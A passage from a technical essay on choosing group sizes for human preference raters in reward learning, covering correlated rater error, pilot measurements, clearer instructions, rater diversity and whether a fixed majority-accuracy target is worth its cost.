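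The same pilot measures the share of raters who prefer the better item, with a margin of about 2.5 percentage points. If raters err independently, that uncertainty puts the required group size between 13 and 25, which is manageable. If rho is 0.05, the required size could be as low as 36, or there may be no size that works. Both measurements also need reference answers for the pilot's pairs.

A sensible plan is to start with the 2,000 votes and continue only if the result is ambiguous. If the interval for rho lies entirely above 0.06, the designer can abandon the 90% target without collecting more. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) offers some evidence that measurements of small groups can be used to predict the limits of large ones. Bertalanič and Fortuna measured teams of two to five language models and predicted the effective size of teams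 of up to 30, with an average error of at most 12%. Nobody has shown that the method works for human raters.

### When larger groups are the wrong remedy

Enlarging a group is reasonable while the number of effective votes needed is well below 1/rho. When that number reaches half of 1/rho, the group has to be about twice as large as it would be with independent raters, and the required size climbs steeply from there. For 17 effective votes, this point is at a rho of about 0.03. If rho is higher, the designer should first try to reduce the shared error or choose clearer pairs.

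If most raters get the same pairs wrong, the instructions are the first thing to check. *Thomson* (2026) cites a review that found at least one of eight recurring weaknesses in 77% of the evaluation guidelines it examined from major language-processing conferences. These weaknesses include ambiguous definitions, unclear scales and a lack of advice on unusual cases. The designer can check a draft for them before anyone votes. If better instructions reduced rho from 0.05 to 0.02, the groups could shrink from 108 raters to 26, and the pool could judge 450 pairs a day instead of 100.

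*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested whether instructions can change how people vote. In one of its examples, a driver may earn more points in one clip but make better decisions in the other, so the right vote depends on what the designer wants raters to judge. Training people to use a particular criterion brought their votes close to it. Changing only the wording of the question also helped, but not for every criterion. When people applied their training to a new task, the effect disappeared, possibly because of fatigue. The designer should therefore train raters on the real task, then repeat part of the pilot.

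Recruiting different kinds of raters can also lower rho. Bertalanič and Fortuna tested several changes, including to how models communicated, but only mixing different models raised the limit on effective team size. For people, this might mean adding raters from other backgrounds, provided they can do the task equally well.

If raters err mainly because the two policies are nearly equal, the designer should make the policies differ more. Under the Bradley-Terry model, raising the share of raters who prefer the better policy from 65% to 70% requires a reward gap about 37% larger. For small changes to a policy, a perturbation about 37% longer should roughly achieve this, as long as the error from curvature stays small.

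Clear pairs suit the second design but not the first. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) recommends asking about near-ties when training a reward model, because those votes are the most informative. Anyone running both designs should therefore choose different pairs for each. However, careful selection may not help with real raters. When Zhou and Biyik tested several selection methods on crowdsourced human preferences, none did better than random selection.

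The 90% target may be a mistake. Under the rough rule we used earlier to compare batch sizes, progress is proportional to the number of comparisons times (2P − 1)², where P is the chance that the majority is right. At a rho of 0.05, groups of 17 give 700 × 0.67², or about 310 units a day, while groups of 108 give only about 64. Single votes on 12,000 different pairs would give 1,080 units a day if the learner can test a separate perturbation on each pair and combine the results.

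Groups make sense when pairs are expensive. If a pair costs as much as ten votes, the same rule gives groups of about 15 when raters err independently and about ten when rho is 0.05. Shared error therefore makes the best group size smaller if the designer wants the most progress for the money, and larger only if each decision has to meet a fixed standard. A fixed standard is reasonable for a physical robot that a single bad update could damage, but a simulated robot can usually recover from one.
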